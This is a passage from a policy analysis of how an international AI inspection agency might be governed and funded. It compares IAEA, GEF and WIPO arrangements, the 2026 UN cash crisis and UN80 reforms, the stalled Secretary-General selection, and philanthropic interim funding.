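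Developing countries have good reason to insist on fair representation before they sign a treaty on AI, because they may not be able to get it afterwards. They can also argue that giving seats to technical leaders rewards those countries for a lead that the agency is supposed to help others narrow. Iran complained in 2015 of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of some countries on the IAEA's Board. Britain and the United States defended the Board's authority and the 1999 amendment as the way to change its membership.

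The countries with frontier laboratories have a reasonable argument too, since they would pay most of the cost and undergo nearly all of the inspections. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, uses a compromise. When its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from 60% of the member countries and from countries that provided 60% of the money. If an AI agency used this rule and the UN's scale of contributions, the United States and China could block a decision together, but neither could alone. A large enough group of poor countries could also block one.

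### A budget of $200 million

Most UN organisations divide their costs by a scale based mainly on national income. The IAEA's General Conference sets its own scale on the same principles. The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026) puts the US share of the UN budget at 22%, China's at 20% and India's at 1.1%. The other percentages below come from the UN scale for 2025 to 2027. The last column shows what each country would owe if the United States paid nothing and the others covered the gap in proportion to their shares.

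| Payer | Share | Contribution | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | $44.0 million | 0 |
| China | 20.0% | $40.0 million | $51.3 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | $13.9 million | $17.8 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $11.4 million | $14.6 million |
| Britain | 4.0% | $8.0 million | $10.2 million |
| France | 3.9% | $7.7 million | $9.9 million |
| India | 1.1% | $2.2 million | $2.8 million |
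| All others | 36.4% | $72.8 million | $93.4 million |

If nobody covered the $44 million gap and the agency spent at an even rate, its money would run out on 12 October. If China also withheld its share, the money would last until the end of July.

If the other members covered the American share, each would pay 28% more. These are small sums for a rich government, but the political effect might be larger because China would then pay more than a quarter of the budget. American officials who already fear that rivals will capture an agency would have a new argument for staying out.

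Under the IAEA's rules, a member normally loses its vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. In this example, the United States would lose its vote when it owed $88 million. The rule encourages governments to pay, but a government that has already lost its vote has less reason to resume participating.

The IAEA's regular budget was a little over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s, and more than a third of it went on verification. An AI agency with $200 million a year would have less than half the IAEA's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the agency could employ about 800 people, compared with roughly 2,500 at the IAEA. That staff would be enough to inspect a few dozen large data centres and test the leading models, but probably not to run a joint laboratory as well.

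Fees could replace some government funding. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN specialized agency, earns most of its income from people and companies that register patents and trademarks. If ten frontier developers each paid $20 million a year, an AI agency would depend on the companies it inspected rather than on any government's budget, so the treaty would have to fix the fees in advance and oblige governments to collect them.

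### The UN's cash shortage and UN80

The UN is now a poor source of funding for a new agency. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and the organisation abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Guterres had proposed deeper cuts, of 15% in spending and almost 19% in staff.

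Smaller budgets do not help if members fail to pay. In July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said, "We don't have cash beyond August". The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years, China had yet to pay about $430 million for 2026, and only 119 of the 193 members had sent their contributions. Ramanathan planned to delay other payments so that the leaders' meeting in September could go ahead, and it did. *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in October India was still calling the level of unpaid dues "unacceptably high".

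One of the UN's rules had made the shortage worse. When the organisation spent less than its budget, it had to return the difference to its members, even if it had underspent because they had not paid. The General Assembly suspended this rule on 30 June. Ndhikwa reports for the Namibian site nbcnews.na that, under a trial arrangement, the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. That should prevent some refunds of money it never received, but Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) warns that severe funding problems remain.

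Guterres started a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025, for the UN's 80th anniversary. De Mooij's *Reform Meets Code* describes its three parts: cutting costs, reducing duplication among the tasks governments have given the UN, and changing the UN's structure. The proposals include merging the UN's population fund with its agency for women, and its development programme with the office that manages its projects. Governments have to approve the larger changes. The Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026) says they must decide whether UN80 becomes "implementation or a filing exercise".

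Creating a new UN body while merging old ones would be awkward. A subsidiary body funded from the regular budget would take money from other programmes, and $200 million is almost 6% of that budget. A separate treaty organisation would have its own accounts, so late payments to the UN could not directly stop it from paying salaries, but it would bill the same governments.

### A vacancy at the top of the UN

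The Security Council also has to find a successor to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. It recommends a candidate, who needs nine votes and no veto, and the General Assembly then appoints that person. On 30 November the Council held its tenth informal poll without settling on a candidate. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the results for four of the eight candidates.

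| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has enough votes but not the consent of all five permanent members. Grossi, the only one of the four candidates who runs an inspectorate, is well behind. The UN Charter does not state what happens if the Security Council fails to agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect that an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker.

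A caretaker could keep the UN running but would have little authority to press governments for the framework on AI that Guterres wants by November 2027. That lack of authority is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of money or American opposition, since a Secretary-General cannot create an agency anyway. The American government led the negotiations that produced the IAEA. The deadlock is more worrying because it suggests the five powers agree on little, and an agency with inspectors would need several of them to cooperate for years.

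### Starting with voluntary or philanthropic money

Harris and Deb would not wait for any of this. In 2024 they proposed that philanthropists pay for an Interim International AI Institution. It would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years, at a total cost in the tens of millions of dollars. The experts would help any government writing an AI law, draft a model system for licensing and registering AI systems, and bring together the bodies that write technical standards. They would also record what worked and what did not, so that the UN could take over the institution within three years.

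The UN has taken private money in a crisis before. In 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues, the media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion. He set up a foundation to channel the money, and UN officials help decide how to use it. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018 and 2019, second only to the American government's $893 million.

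An interim AI body could be useful within months. Its staff could test any public model, advise small countries and run an incident desk. They could not enter a laboratory without an invitation, because donors who pay inspectors' salaries cannot give them a right of entry.

Donors also bring their own interests. Harris and Deb accept that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical, and want checks on the funders and, eventually, a democratic mandate. Deb helps run a foundation that funds AI projects, so he has some stake in the idea. Conflicts of interest are a greater danger in AI than in most fields because many of the largest recent fortunes come from technology companies. A donor with shares in a developer could lose a lot of money from one bad test result. The institution would need to publish every gift, limit how much any one donor could give, and refuse money from people with large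 holdings in the companies it tested.

Voluntary contributions from governments would avoid some of these conflicts. If the interim institution cost $60 million over three years, the 20 countries that first signed the leaders' call could fund it by giving $1 million each a year. But contributors could stop giving or pay only for the work they like, and other governments may be content to let them keep paying. If governments had not agreed on a permanent agency by the end of the third year, the institution would have to raise the money again or dismiss its experts.
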